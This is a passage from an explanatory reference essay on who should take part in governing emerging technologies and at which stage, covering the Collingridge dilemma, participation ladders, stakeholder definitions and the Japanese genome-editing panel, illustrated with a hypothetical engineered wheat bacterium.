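# Who should take part in governing an emerging technology, and at which stage

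## Emerging technologies, their stages, and why timing matters

Technology governance is how people and institutions with some power over a technology steer it. They include researchers, research funders, company managers, legislators and regulators, and sometimes the neighbours of a test site or laypeople, meaning people with no professional or financial connection to the technology. People have long disagreed about which of them should take part, and when. They argued about it in the 1970s debates over recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another). They are arguing about it again over gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population), solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight away to cool the planet), mirror life (proposed organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules) and, most of all now, artificial intelligence.

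It is hard to decide who should take part without also deciding when. A farmer whom a laboratory consults before it has built anything knows different things, and can change different things, than she would twenty years later with the product in her soil.

### What makes a technology "emerging"

Writers on innovation used the phrase "emerging technology" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) narrowed 2,201 publications with the phrase or a near variant in the title to 12 core studies that helped define it. No attribute appeared in all 12. Nine mentioned a large impact, but only two mentioned novelty. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin built a five-attribute definition from the overlap.

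Radical novelty means that the technology works on a different basic principle from its rivals, as an electric engine does compared with a petrol one, or that an existing technology is put to a very different use. It doesn't require new science; smartphones mostly combined parts that already existed. Relatively fast growth is measured against other technologies in the same field, by counting researchers, money, papers, patents or products. Coherence means that the work has separated from its parent fields and formed its own community, whose members recognise one another as working on the same thing. Prominent impact can extend across the economy or be quite narrow, as when a diagnostic test changes how doctors treat a single disease.

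The last attribute, uncertainty and ambiguity, matters most for who should take part. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, the list itself is incomplete or disputed, partly because different groups have different values and see the technology differently. More data can reduce uncertainty, but it cannot by itself settle a disagreement over what the technology is for.

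The attributes of an emerging technology rise and fall as it ages. In what Rotolo and colleagues call pre-emergence, novelty is high, growth is slow or has not begun, and the technology may never develop further. During emergence, the technology grows quickly and becomes more coherent while its novelty declines. In post-emergence, growth is steady or falling and the consequences are much better understood. Rotolo and colleagues also caution that umbrella labels such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology group together technologies with different makers, uses and risks. The same is true of AI, and *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) uses attributes of this kind to look for emerging technologies within it. Usefully identifying who has a stake in AI therefore requires specifying which AI technology is meant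 and what it is used for.

### Governance in the broad sense

Governance includes more than what legislatures and regulators do. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018), writing for the OECD, take it to cover political, economic and administrative authority over how a technology develops, spreads and operates. This includes standards and customs as well as regulation, and the activities of firms, civil society groups and professional communities. In a contribution to the same chapter, David Guston, who directs a school for the study of innovation at Arizona State University, also includes the creative choices that researchers make in the laboratory. On this view, a funder is governing when it pays for a project only on condition that the work stays in a sealed greenhouse, and a profession is governing if its members would shun a colleague for skipping a safety review, even where no law requires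 the review.

A broad definition of governance is useful because much of what shapes a technology in its first years happens before any regulator has a product to examine, and a narrow definition would miss that period. OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) accordingly names funders, researchers, innovators and civil society alongside regulators. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) also uses a broad definition to map how the world handles its largest dangers. For asteroid impacts, it finds that scientists and engineers in space agencies and research institutions do most of the governing, with a United Nations committee at the centre. The drawback of a broad definition is that nearly anything can count as governance. A workable limit is to include only deliberate steering through laws, funding conditions, professional norms, standards and company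 decisions.

### Five stages

Suppose engineers want to alter a soil bacterium so that it supplies nitrogen to wheat, which would let farmers buy less fertiliser.

1. Aims and funding. A ministry and a seed company each decide that self-fertilising wheat is worth paying for. In doing so they also decide, perhaps without noticing, that some other route to the same end (better crop rotation, say) will get less.
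2. Research and publication. A university team builds the bacterium in a greenhouse, chooses whether to give it a genetic off-switch, and decides how much of the method to publish.
3. Testing. The team spreads the bacterium over a few hectares beside a village, whose fields and stream might pick it up.
4. Release. A regulator grants a licence, and the company sets its terms and sells to the first farmers.
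5. Wide use. The bacterium lives in a third of the world's wheat land. Fertiliser plants have closed. A side effect that nobody had looked for turns up in rivers.

The stages used here are this reference's own, and each begins roughly where a different set of people starts making the decisions. Engineers more often use technology readiness levels, which NASA, the US space agency, introduced in the 1980s as a scale of seven steps, later nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. Level 1 is preliminary research on the basic concept, laboratory demonstration comes at about level 4, and at level 9 the technology works inside a product in its intended environment, according to *Technology Readiness Levels* from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The scale measures whether a technology works. It starts after someone has chosen the aim and has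 no step for the period when large numbers of people depend on the result, so it leaves out two of the periods when who decides is most open.

Technologies do not always go through the stages in order. Wireless communication, an example that Rotolo and colleagues borrow from earlier work, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was then used to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then for broadcasting, and then for Wi-Fi, and it was radically new in each field it entered. Each move returned the technology to an early stage and affected new people. Technologies can also skip stages. A software company can go from research to millions of users with hardly any testing in between, and in the wheat case anybody with a competent laboratory could follow the published method and spread the bacterium without asking the village.

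### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology to prevent them. These conditions tend to hold at different times. In the early stages, people can control the technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

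The dilemma therefore combines a problem of knowledge with a problem of power. Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects of driving on social life. Decades later the effects were obvious, but hardly anybody could change them. Change becomes harder for a technical reason, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many, and for a political reason, because the people and firms who gain from a technology organise to defend it. In the wheat case, the closed fertiliser plants are the technical obstacle, and the seed company's shareholders and customers are the political one.

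In practice the dilemma is noticeable, but it does not make control as futile as its starkest wording suggests. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma's two problems, limited knowledge and limited control, can ease separately. A new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. Regulators who have never seen a particular engine still know what its exhaust gases do, and although millions of dirty cars were on the roads before the rules took effect, the rules largely caught up. With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge was poorer but control was easier, because competent organisations ran a limited number of standardised or closely watched systems with several layers of protection. The hard cases are risks with a newly discovered mechanism, risks that depend mostly on how people and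 politics respond, and capabilities too diffuse to pin down. Parson acknowledges that the account is broad, and its sorting of cases is a judgement rather than a count. It is still a useful warning about AI, which looks much more like the hard cases than the easier ones.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. Building the off-switch into the bacterium would be one such decision. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can say early on how much of it is worth paying for, because, as Collingridge himself argued, a technology's consequences are hard to predict at that stage. This objection seriously weakens the idea that every technology should be as correctable as possible, but it is less of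 a problem for the milder rule Croy ends up with, which is to keep some correctable options among the alternatives under development. Croy also points out that for most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing and learning too late. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

The dilemma affects participants whether they are invited early or late. If the villagers take part while the ministry is still choosing what to fund, they can change almost everything, but nobody can tell them what the bacterium will do to their stream. What little knowledge exists may belong only to those closely involved in the development work, as the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki observes, so the villagers depend on the developers for the facts. Their objections might also close off an option before anybody has explored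 it, a risk of early intervention that Winickoff and Pfotenhauer raise. If the villagers are invited only once the bacterium is in a third of the world's wheat land, they can describe the damage in detail, but the people they tell can no longer do much about it.

The usual remedy is upstream engagement, which brings the public in while aims and research directions are still open. Starting early does not guarantee that they are. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports the criticism that such exercises stay marginal while others make the key commitments elsewhere, often even earlier. If the ministry and the company signed their contract in March, a public meeting in April comes after a key commitment, even though the bacterium is years away.

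### Degrees of participation

Most participation falls into four degrees: being informed (by a leaflet, for example), being consulted, sharing the decision, and holding a veto over the project. The table applies these degrees to the field trial and gives the nearest match in two older schemes, one by Sherry Arnstein and one by Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer.

| Degree | The village and the field trial | Nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder | Nearest type in Rowe and Frewer |
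|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The team sends every household a notice | Informing | Communication |
| Being consulted | The team asks for objections, then decides alone | Consultation or placation | Consultation |
| Sharing the decision | Village delegates and the team settle the site and conditions together | Partnership | Participation |
| Holding a veto | No trial goes ahead unless the village agrees | Delegated power, roughly | No fixed match |

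Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight forms of participation in United States planning programmes by how much power citizens had over the end product. She counted the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation because their real purpose is to let powerholders "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. An open evening at which the seed company calms the villagers' nerves belongs there, so it is not one of the four degrees. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, according to a summary by INVENT, a European research project on culture. The table omits citizen control because it would mean the village running the trial itself.

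*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts these mechanisms by the direction in which information flows. In communication, it flows from the sponsor of an exercise to the public, in consultation from the public to the sponsor, and in participation both ways. The typology divides communication into four classes of mechanism, consultation into six and participation into four.

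Power and information exchange occur separately more often than the table implies. The company could hold a year of excellent two-way discussion with the village and then plant exactly where it had always intended. Rowe and Frewer would call that participation, but on Arnstein's ladder it is no better than tokenism. A landowner who refuses the trial without giving a reason has a veto but has exchanged almost no information with anyone. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, notes that most typologies either rank forms of participation from most to least legitimate or sort them by design. The four degrees rank influence, not merit, since giving a particular group more influence may be a bad idea. The order is also imperfect at the top, because a veto lets the village stop a trial but does not let it help design a better one.

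How much influence a degree of participation gives people also depends heavily on the stage at which they take part. In a passage that the disability charity CBM reprints in *The ladder of citizen participation*, Arnstein remarks that people who get information late in planning have little opportunity to influence a programme designed "for their benefit". Being consulted on what the ministry should fund could easily give people more influence than a veto over the tenth renewal of a sales licence.

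### Catastrophic technologies

Most of the successes in Parson's survey happened because societies could observe failures small enough to survive and then tighten the rules. Parson says that lagging behind and catching up counts as success only where nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. For some technologies, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to catch up.

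A catastrophic technology is one with a credible chance of killing a large share of humanity or permanently crippling civilisation. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold for a global catastrophic risk at a plausible loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or over 800 million people today. They reserve the term "existential risk" for plausible paths to human extinction or to a drastic and permanent curtailment of society's progress.

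The 10% threshold is a convention. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says that no precise definition is universally accepted and that an exact cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. Few events in history have been that large. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's population, about a tenth of everyone then alive, according to Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*. The "credible chance" part of the definition is looser because it has no agreed number, and people who accept the 10% threshold can still disagree completely about which technologies could cross it.

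Many technologies are harmful or controversial but fall far below the threshold. Parson's figures for electricity illustrate the gap. The Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed about 35 people quickly and was projected to cause roughly 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010 alone. People feared nuclear power far more, even though coal did far more harm of this kind. Both death tolls are more than 10,000 times smaller than the threshold.

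A catastrophic technology differs from a merely harmful one in that its damage can grow. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask of any extinction risk how it starts causing damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it then reaches everyone. For a wheat bacterium that poisons one valley, only the first question has an answer. The bacterium would become a possible catastrophic risk if somebody gave a credible account of how it could spread unaided and ruin staple crops across continents, and that account might arrive at any stage, including after release. The label can also fit only some versions or uses of a technology. Rhodes and Kemp, for example, single out certain AI systems and end uses as possible global catastrophic risks. An official could list the people with something to lose in the valley, but crop failure across continents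 would affect the world's population. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, then becomes very demanding.

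## Who has a stake in a technology

Both the seed company's investors and the villagers have something at stake in the wheat trial. The investors may all live more than a thousand kilometres from the plot, but they can end the trial by withdrawing their money. The villagers have no way to end it, even though the bacterium may get into their stream. Most definitions of "stakeholder" include both groups, which makes it easy to forget that many people with a stake in a technology have no say in it.

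### Freeman's definition

The Stanford Research Institute introduced the word "stakeholder" to management in the early 1960s, using it to mean the groups whose support an organisation needs to survive. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, widened it to "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" what an organisation sets out to achieve. The villagers are stakeholders under Freeman's definition but not under the institute's, because the seed company can survive without them.

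Freeman wrote for executives, and he included affected people for a practical reason. Groups that had no influence on firms twenty years earlier had since gained some, largely because firms had ignored the effects of their actions on those groups. An executive who pays attention to the villagers now is less likely to face a lawsuit from them later. Freeman was also practical about legitimacy, arguing that managers should regard a group as legitimate in the sense that it is worth their time and money, whether or not its demands are appropriate. He knew this left open whether all stakeholders have an equally good claim on a company's resources, and he deliberately set that question aside.

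The definition therefore covers more people than the argument for it does. Even if the villagers can never hurt the company, they are still stakeholders, but Freeman's reasoning then gives the company hardly any reason to listen to them. Anyone who uses the word "stakeholder" to protect such people needs a different argument for including them.

Borrowing the word also means replacing the organisation with something else, since a technology rarely belongs to one firm. In value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into computer systems from the start, the system takes the organisation's place. People who use the system are direct stakeholders, and other people whom it affects are indirect ones. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, use a still wider engineering definition, which also covers people who only "perceive themselves to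 be affected". They applied their method to a start-up offering medical consultations by video and arrived at 20 stakeholders. The direct ones included students who might want a sick note on exam day, and elderly people who would benefit but had no internet access. Young doctors whose reputations were too new to earn a good rating were indirect stakeholders. (It is a little odd to call people without internet access direct stakeholders in a video service. The line between direct and indirect is blurrier than it sounds.)

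There is a good case for counting perceived effects, because villagers who wrongly believe that the bacterium causes illness may still organise to stop the trial, and their fear itself harms them. But anybody can claim to feel affected, so a designer who uses this definition has no point at which to stop adding people.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed that managers sort a long list of possible stakeholders by judging each group on three attributes. A group has power if it can use force, money or damage to the company's reputation to get the company to do something it otherwise would not. It has legitimacy if people generally accept its claim as proper. It has urgency if the claim is important to the group and cannot wait. A group with none of these attributes is not a stakeholder, and managers give a group more attention the more of them they believe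 it has.

The table works through the seven combinations for the wheat trial, three weeks before the team spreads the bacterium.

| Attributes | Example | What the company's managers probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | A supermarket chain that could refuse the wheat but has shown no interest | Keep an eye on it |
| Legitimacy only | People who will farm the valley in fifty years | Mention them in the annual report |
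| Urgency only | A student elsewhere who wants the trial's data before her thesis deadline | Leave her emails unanswered |
| Power and legitimacy | The ministry that funds the work | Send it regular reports |
| Power and urgency | Saboteurs who plan to dig up the plot | Hire guards |
| Legitimacy and urgency | The village, whose stream runs past the plot | Hold a meeting, if somebody insists |
| All three | An inspector who has found a fault in the safety barrier and can stop the trial | Repair it that afternoon |

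Mitchell, Agle and Wood call groups in the village's position "dependent" stakeholders, because they need a powerful ally or the managers' goodwill to have their claims met. In theory, a group with two of the three attributes should get a fair amount of attention, but it can easily get none, because attention depends on what managers perceive. The company has someone watching the supermarket and the saboteurs because they can cost it money, but it has nobody watching the stream. If no manager has ever been told how much the village depends on the stream, managers won't see the village's claim as urgent and will soon stop recognizing it as a claim.

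The test is quite plausible as a prediction of whom managers will notice, but as a guide to whom they *should* notice, it favours groups that are already strong. A regulator could sensibly use it to find groups with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, and then give them some. For example, if the law required the village's consent to the trial, the village would immediately move to the bottom row of the table.

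Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to judge because people disagree about who has it. In the table, the saboteurs have none, but some villagers may well regard them as the only people on their side.

### Testing the definitions on a sentencing tool

In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) ask what follows if designers take a definition of "stakeholder" literally. Their example is a computer tool, T, that judges use in sentencing to predict how likely a convicted defendant is to reoffend. Courts in Wisconsin used one such tool, COMPAS. Journalists who audited it found in 2016 that its predictions of future crime differed along racial lines.

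Ajmani and colleagues apply the definition from value-sensitive design to different people. It gives a sensible result for a judge, who uses the tool and whose perspective designers should therefore value. They then apply it to the owner of a for-profit prison.

1. P owns a for-profit prison. (Given)
2. A person is a stakeholder in T if, and only if, the person interacts with T or T affects the person. (Definition)
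3. Designers should value a person's perspective if, and only if, the person is a stakeholder. (What the definition is for)
4. T affects P, because if it predicts too much reoffending, courts could send more people to prison and P would earn more. (From 1)
5. P is therefore a stakeholder in T. (From 2 and 4)
6. Designers should therefore value P's perspective. (From 3 and 5)

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion, as most people would, must also reject at least one premise. Ajmani and colleagues fault the definition because it doesn't distinguish people to whom designers owe something from people who merely stand to make money. In practice, users of value-sensitive design consider only "key" stakeholders, those whom a technology significantly implicates, but the designer decides who qualifies. A prison owner whose income depends on the tool might well still be included.

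One could also keep the definition and give up premise 3, the claim that designers should value every stakeholder's perspective. "Valuing a perspective" covers both listening to what people know and serving what they want, and a designer can do the first without the second. For example, a designer might ask the prison owner how many cells are empty, or how long inmates wait for a place on a training course, without giving any weight to the owner's wish for more inmates. Separating the two meanings removes much of the absurdity.

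The same definition also leaves people out. A legislator who votes on sentencing tools may never use one or be affected by one. Unhappy constituents might vote the legislator out, so Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" to rule out even that effect. The people of Earth have legitimately elected this being to make policy, but it lives light-years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it has no personal interest in its own decisions. Many people would still say that designers should hear from it. The definition excludes it because only interaction and effects count, not legitimate authority.

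Ajmani and colleagues test two repairs. One counts only legitimate stakeholders, meaning those to whom the system, or strictly the people who build and run it, have a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, who is owed nothing beyond the basic rights that everyone has, and includes the alien. But the prison owner is excluded only because the example stipulates that he is not a paying client. If he signed a contract with the toolmaker, he would count as a legitimate stakeholder, though his financial motive would be exactly the same. Including the alien also requires an unstated premise, that designers owe a hearing to whoever has legitimate authority over their product. That premise seems reasonable, but most of the argument depends on it.

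The other fix keeps the broad definition but ranks the stakeholders. Ajmani and colleagues draw on critical race theory to add the premise that designers should give priority to people from systematically marginalised groups. A previously convicted member of a racial minority then ranks above the prison owner, who still counts as a stakeholder. The argument is strong for a sentencing tool with a record like that of COMPAS. It is less helpful for the wheat trial, where the villagers, the farmhands and the poor families who buy bread could each claim to need protection most.

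A thought experiment can show what a definition commits its users to, but not what real people think, and Ajmani and colleagues warn against using one in place of interviews. They point to research on algorithms that predict which families need child-welfare intervention. Including parents in the design gave a fuller understanding of where such an algorithm might fall short, which reasoning about the word "stakeholder" could not have provided.

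### What each group knows, wants and controls

The examples of the prison owner and the alien suggest that the word covers several questions, including whom the technology affects, who has authority over it, who knows something that decision-makers need, and who could stop it. The table below gives the usual answers for fourteen groups. One person can belong to several groups, such as a biologist who works for the seed company, owns shares in it and lives beside the field.

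| Group | Knows | Wants | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | How the technology works and where it fails | Discoveries, credit, the next grant | Experiments, safety features, what they disclose |
| Research funders | Which proposals are competing for money | Results that justify the spending | Grants and their conditions |
| Universities | Who is doing what in their laboratories | Prestige, income, no scandals | Facilities, jobs, ethics and safety committees |
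| Publishers | New results before most people see them | Important papers and a good name | Peer review, how much of a risky method to print |
| Companies | Costs, designs, unpublished test results | Profit and a lead over rivals | Product design, price, speed of release |
| Investors | The finances of competing ventures | A return on their money | Capital, often seats on the board |
| Employees | Everyday practice, including the shortcuts | Pay, safe work, a product they can defend | Their labour, the option of speaking out |
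| Regulators | The law, past failures, confidential filings | Safety and public confidence | Licences, inspections, penalties |
| Armed forces | Threats and military uses, some of them secret | An advantage over adversaries | Large budgets, secrecy |
| Insurers | What past accidents cost | Risks they can put a price on | Premiums, exclusions, refusal of cover |
| Users | How the product behaves in ordinary life | Something useful at a fair price | Purchases, uses the maker never planned |
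| Host communities | Local land, water and habits | Safety and a share of the benefits | Cooperation, and consent where the law requires it |
| Campaign groups | Particular harms, often in great detail | A change of policy | Publicity, lawsuits, their members' support |
| Laypeople | Their own values and circumstances | Benefits without unfair burdens | Their votes, and little else directly |

Each group's chance to use its knowledge and influence depends heavily on the stage of development. Even at a single stage, control over a technology is usually split among several institutions. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes this division in the United States for genome editing, which means changing DNA at chosen points. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, judges the safety and effectiveness of treatments that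 edit a patient's own body cells. Legislators attach conditions to the government's budget that prevent the agency from considering applications involving edited embryos intended for pregnancy. Other funding rules restrict some research on embryos. Together, these rules form a strong barrier, although no single genome-editing law created it.

Control and knowledge often belong to different groups. Early genome editing with CRISPR, the best-known tool, cut both strands of the DNA, so safety reviewers learned to look for large deletions and rearrangements at the cut. A newer method, base editing, changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Bao and colleagues warn that reviewers using a system designed around cutting may pay too little attention to base editing's own faults, such as unwanted changes to neighbouring letters. A regulator with full legal power over a treatment may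 therefore still need somebody else to explain what to test for.

### Experts with something to gain

The people best able to explain an emerging technology often work in the laboratories and companies that hope to use it. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave a regulator impartial but badly informed, while putting these experts in charge would let them judge their own work.

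The Japanese government's Expert Panel on Bioethics, the country's highest policymaking body on the subject, faced this problem when it considered research that edits the DNA of human embryos. In *Stakeholder Involvement in the Governance of Human Genome Editing in Japan*, Aikyo, Kogetsu and Kato (2023) traced what researchers, government and the public each contributed to the discussions of the panel and a task force under it. They analysed the public minutes of 36 meetings between April 2016 and January 2020, along with presentations and reports.

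Four scientific societies, many of whose members used genome editing, offered to help. Their representatives suggested that the government write broad guidelines and the societies handle scientific matters. In October 2016 the panel discussed three versions of a central ethics board in which the societies would take part, to remedy the uneven quality of reviews at individual institutions. The panel and the societies then disagreed over policy, and by May 2017 the proposals had effectively failed. The researchers still stayed involved. The presidents of two societies joined the task force, and a report from the Japanese Association of Medical Sciences on the scientific case for such research was one of the main reasons the panel came to support studying diseases in surplus embryos.

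Aikyo and colleagues favour this kind of collaboration over leaving researchers to govern themselves, because it uses researchers' expertise without giving them the final say. That seems right, although the medical association's report shows how much influence people can have without the final say. A safer default is to consult experts who have a stake fully, publish what they stand to gain, and share the decision mainly with people who have less to gain or lose.

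The study has a conflict of this kind itself, because Kato sat on the panel from 2010 to 2020. He presumably understood the meetings better than an outsider would have, but he also had a reason to think well of them. The study's most favourable judgement is that government management of the panel caused no significant bias. It bases this on some sharp criticisms from members and on the participation of societies and patient groups. This evidence is rather weak, because officials chose most of the agenda and the members, and the minutes leave out both the private exchanges between officials and members and the views of anyone the officials did not invite.

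### The public as many publics

The Japanese study is more convincing on who counted as "the public" in practice. The panel's rules called for some members to speak from a "general standpoint", and journalists often filled this role. Journalists are not specialists in medicine or law, but they are hardly typical citizens, and critics in Japan have long objected that reporters on government councils have their own conflict of interest. Members of the public could also send written comments, but only on draft reports, when it was already difficult to raise a new issue.

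Patients took part in a different way, through a member of the Japan Patients Association who sat on the task force and through two hearings that the panel held with patient representatives. The panel had previously reserved hearings mostly for experts. One speaker led an association for people with Fabry disease, an inherited disorder, and their families. He asked for careful research that would lead to fair access to treatment, and explained that symptoms differ greatly between people with the same diagnosis. He was a layperson in the sense used here, but he knew things about the disease that a laboratory scientist might not. He also had far more at stake than a passer-by at one of the dialogue events the government held with a science museum. Participants at one of those events worried that many people did not know the discussion was taking place.

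Religious groups were missing from the panel's discussion of genome editing, and none of its members was a scholar of religion. When the panel discussed stem cells in the early 2000s, it had such a member and heard presentations on Buddhism, Christianity and Oomoto, a small Shinto sect. Aikyo and colleagues think the absence probably reflects the modest part religion plays in Japanese debates on genome editing, and they contrast Japan with France and Italy, where religion had a crucial effect on policy. Industry was also largely absent from the panel's discussion.

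One "representative of the public" therefore cannot speak for patients, believers and the merely curious. An organiser has to decide which differences matter for the technology. Inherited disease and religious belief matter for embryo editing. For the wheat bacterium, the difference between people who drink from the stream and people who buy the bread might matter more. Dividing the public into more groups can make agreement harder, because each new group can bring a demand that conflicts with the others. Aikyo and colleagues also note that the panel never set up a lasting mechanism for patients or religious groups, so the next panel could leave either of them out.

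### People who cannot attend

Future people have a stake in a technology but can't take part in decisions about it. An inherited change to an embryo's DNA could affect descendants who never agreed to it, and a bacterium that escapes into the soil could still be there when the villagers' great-grandchildren farm the valley. By the test of Mitchell, Agle and Wood, these people have a legitimate claim but no power. Their claim also rarely seems urgent, even when an irreversible decision is due next week.

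A United Nations advisory body proposed that AI be governed inclusively, "by and for the benefit of all". *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* (Saad, 2024), a submission with 17 signatories at Oxford and New York University, responds that some "moral stakeholders", meaning beings whose interests count, may be unable to take part in governing anything. These include infants, some people with cognitive impairments, future humans, some animals, and perhaps future AI systems. Because a reader could take "all" to mean only those who can take part, the submission recommends cutting "by" and adding that governance should also benefit those who cannot participate. This change recognises that a being can have interests without being able to express them, but it does not explain how anybody should find out what those interests are. A government could also misuse the removal of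 "by" as an excuse not to consult people who *can* speak.

Somebody alive now has to act on behalf of future people, either by applying a standard or by filling an office. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed a standard when it concluded that heritable genome editing could be acceptable if it was consistent with the future person's welfare and with social justice. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot overrule them.

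Both approaches rely on guesses that future people can never correct. A guess is fairly safe when it concerns basic needs, since people in a hundred years will almost certainly want clean water and working farmland. It is much less safe when it depends on their values, such as whether they would rather inherit an edited gene or the disease it prevents. Because future people can't object, these guesses are also easy to abuse. The seed company can say that they will need cheap wheat, and its opponents can say that they will need healthy rivers. A representative's case is stronger when it rests on needs that both sides already accept, and when later generations can reverse the decision.

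## Matching groups to stages

A ministry that has listed everyone with a stake in the wheat bacterium, including the people who will farm the valley in fifty years, still has to decide whom to invite and when. That depends on why it wants other people involved. *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), by Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives three reasons for involving them. It also examines five ways for laypeople to influence decisions about risk: public hearings, ballot initiatives, surveys, negotiated rule-making and citizens' review panels.

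He called the reasons substantive (participation can produce better decisions), normative (it can respect the rights of the people affected) and instrumental (it can make them readier to trust the result). Most organisers would accept all three without noticing that each is a reason to invite different people.

### Better decisions, rights and trust

The argument that participation improves decisions starts from Fiorino's claim that laypeople can judge risks as well as experts, and sometimes better. If the ministry wants participation for this reason, it should invite people who know something the decision-makers don't, early enough for that knowledge to change the decision. A villager who knows that the stream floods the lower field every April should speak before the team picks a site, and a farmer who already gets most of her nitrogen by rotating wheat with beans should speak before the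 ministry pays for anything. The ministry need not invite people who have nothing to add, however much they stand to lose, and it can stop holding meetings once new participants only repeat what earlier ones said.

People's values also count as knowledge here. In the 1989 article *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino reports Harvey Brooks's argument that experts can estimate the likely consequences of a choice, but laypeople must "represent societal values to the experts". A toxicologist can say how much nitrogen the stream will carry, but she has no special authority on how much of it is acceptable in exchange for cheaper bread.

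The argument from rights supports including a different group. Fiorino argued that leaving decisions to technical experts conflicts with democratic ideals, even where the experts would choose well. On this view, the ministry should invite everyone whom a decision exposes to harm, whether or not they know anything useful, and do so before the exposure begins. That means before the field trial for the villagers, and before release for people who buy the bread. Rights also support a higher degree of participation, because someone who may object to a risk but can't refuse it has only a weak right. Rights give less guidance about funding, because a project in a sealed greenhouse exposes hardly anyone. Still, taxpayers have a claim to influence how the ministry spends their money, and the villagers have some claim too, since each new commitment makes the trial harder to stop.

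An organiser who wants trust would invite the people whose refusal could stop the technology, and would do so before they hear about it from somebody else. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the government of Delhi decided on its own to install surveillance systems in classrooms. Teachers and parents resisted strongly, and opponents challenged the decision in the Delhi High Court. Asking teachers and parents first might not have prevented this, but the government would have learned of their objections before committing itself.

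Trust is the easiest of the three reasons to abuse. A seed company that wants only acceptance has no motive to give the village more influence than acceptance requires, and it may find hospitality, such as a good lunch, a less expensive way to win people over. Participation can also fail to produce trust. Fiorino reports that Robert Reich, who favoured public deliberation, warned that it may create controversy instead of reducing it. If the villagers study the plans and discover that the safety barrier is badly designed, their trust ought to fall.

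Whom a ministry involves, and when, depends on its reason for involving people. If it wanted better decisions, it would consult a soil ecologist abroad who has watched a similar bacterium escape, while the team is still designing the bacterium. If it cared about rights, it would consult a newcomer to the village before the trial, even one who knows nothing about soil and never complains. If it wanted trust, it would consult a television cook who lives far away but could turn a million shoppers against the bread, before the wheat goes on sale.

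The reasons for including people can also conflict over a single group. Suppose the trial is safe and valuable, but the village would refuse it because of a mistaken fear. Someone who cares only about the quality of the decision would listen to the villagers and then overrule them, while someone who cares about their rights would accept the refusal, at least if the exposure were serious. The National Academies apply Fiorino's reasons to deliberation about risk and present them as complementary, because deliberation is part of what democracy means and also makes decisions more rational and more legitimate. The reasons often do support the same choice, since the people who drink from a stream tend to know the most about it. When they conflict, it is sensible to base the decision on knowledge if the stakes are small and reversible, on rights if the exposure is serious or permanent, and never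 on the wish for trust alone.

### The case for going upstream

All three reasons can support upstream engagement. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the London think tank Demos, makes the best-known case for it. It describes British efforts to involve the public in science as a series of phases. In 1985 a Royal Society report said that every scientist had a professional duty to promote public understanding of science. The campaigns that followed treated the public mainly as ignorant, an attitude critics call the "deficit model". After rows over mad cow disease, genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine, a House of Lords report in 2000 noted "a new mood for dialogue", and focus groups and citizens' juries multiplied.

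Wilsdon and Willis thought that this still wasn't enough, because organisers restricted the dialogue to particular questions at particular stages, and it remained unclear how the dialogue was linked to the priorities of science. People wanted to discuss risk, but they also wanted to know who owned a technology, who would benefit from it and what purposes it would serve. A villager might accept that the bacterium is harmless and still object to one company owning the only wheat that grows without fertiliser. If the ministry first meets her at a hearing on the safety of the field trial, the chair will correctly tell her that ownership is outside the hearing's scope.

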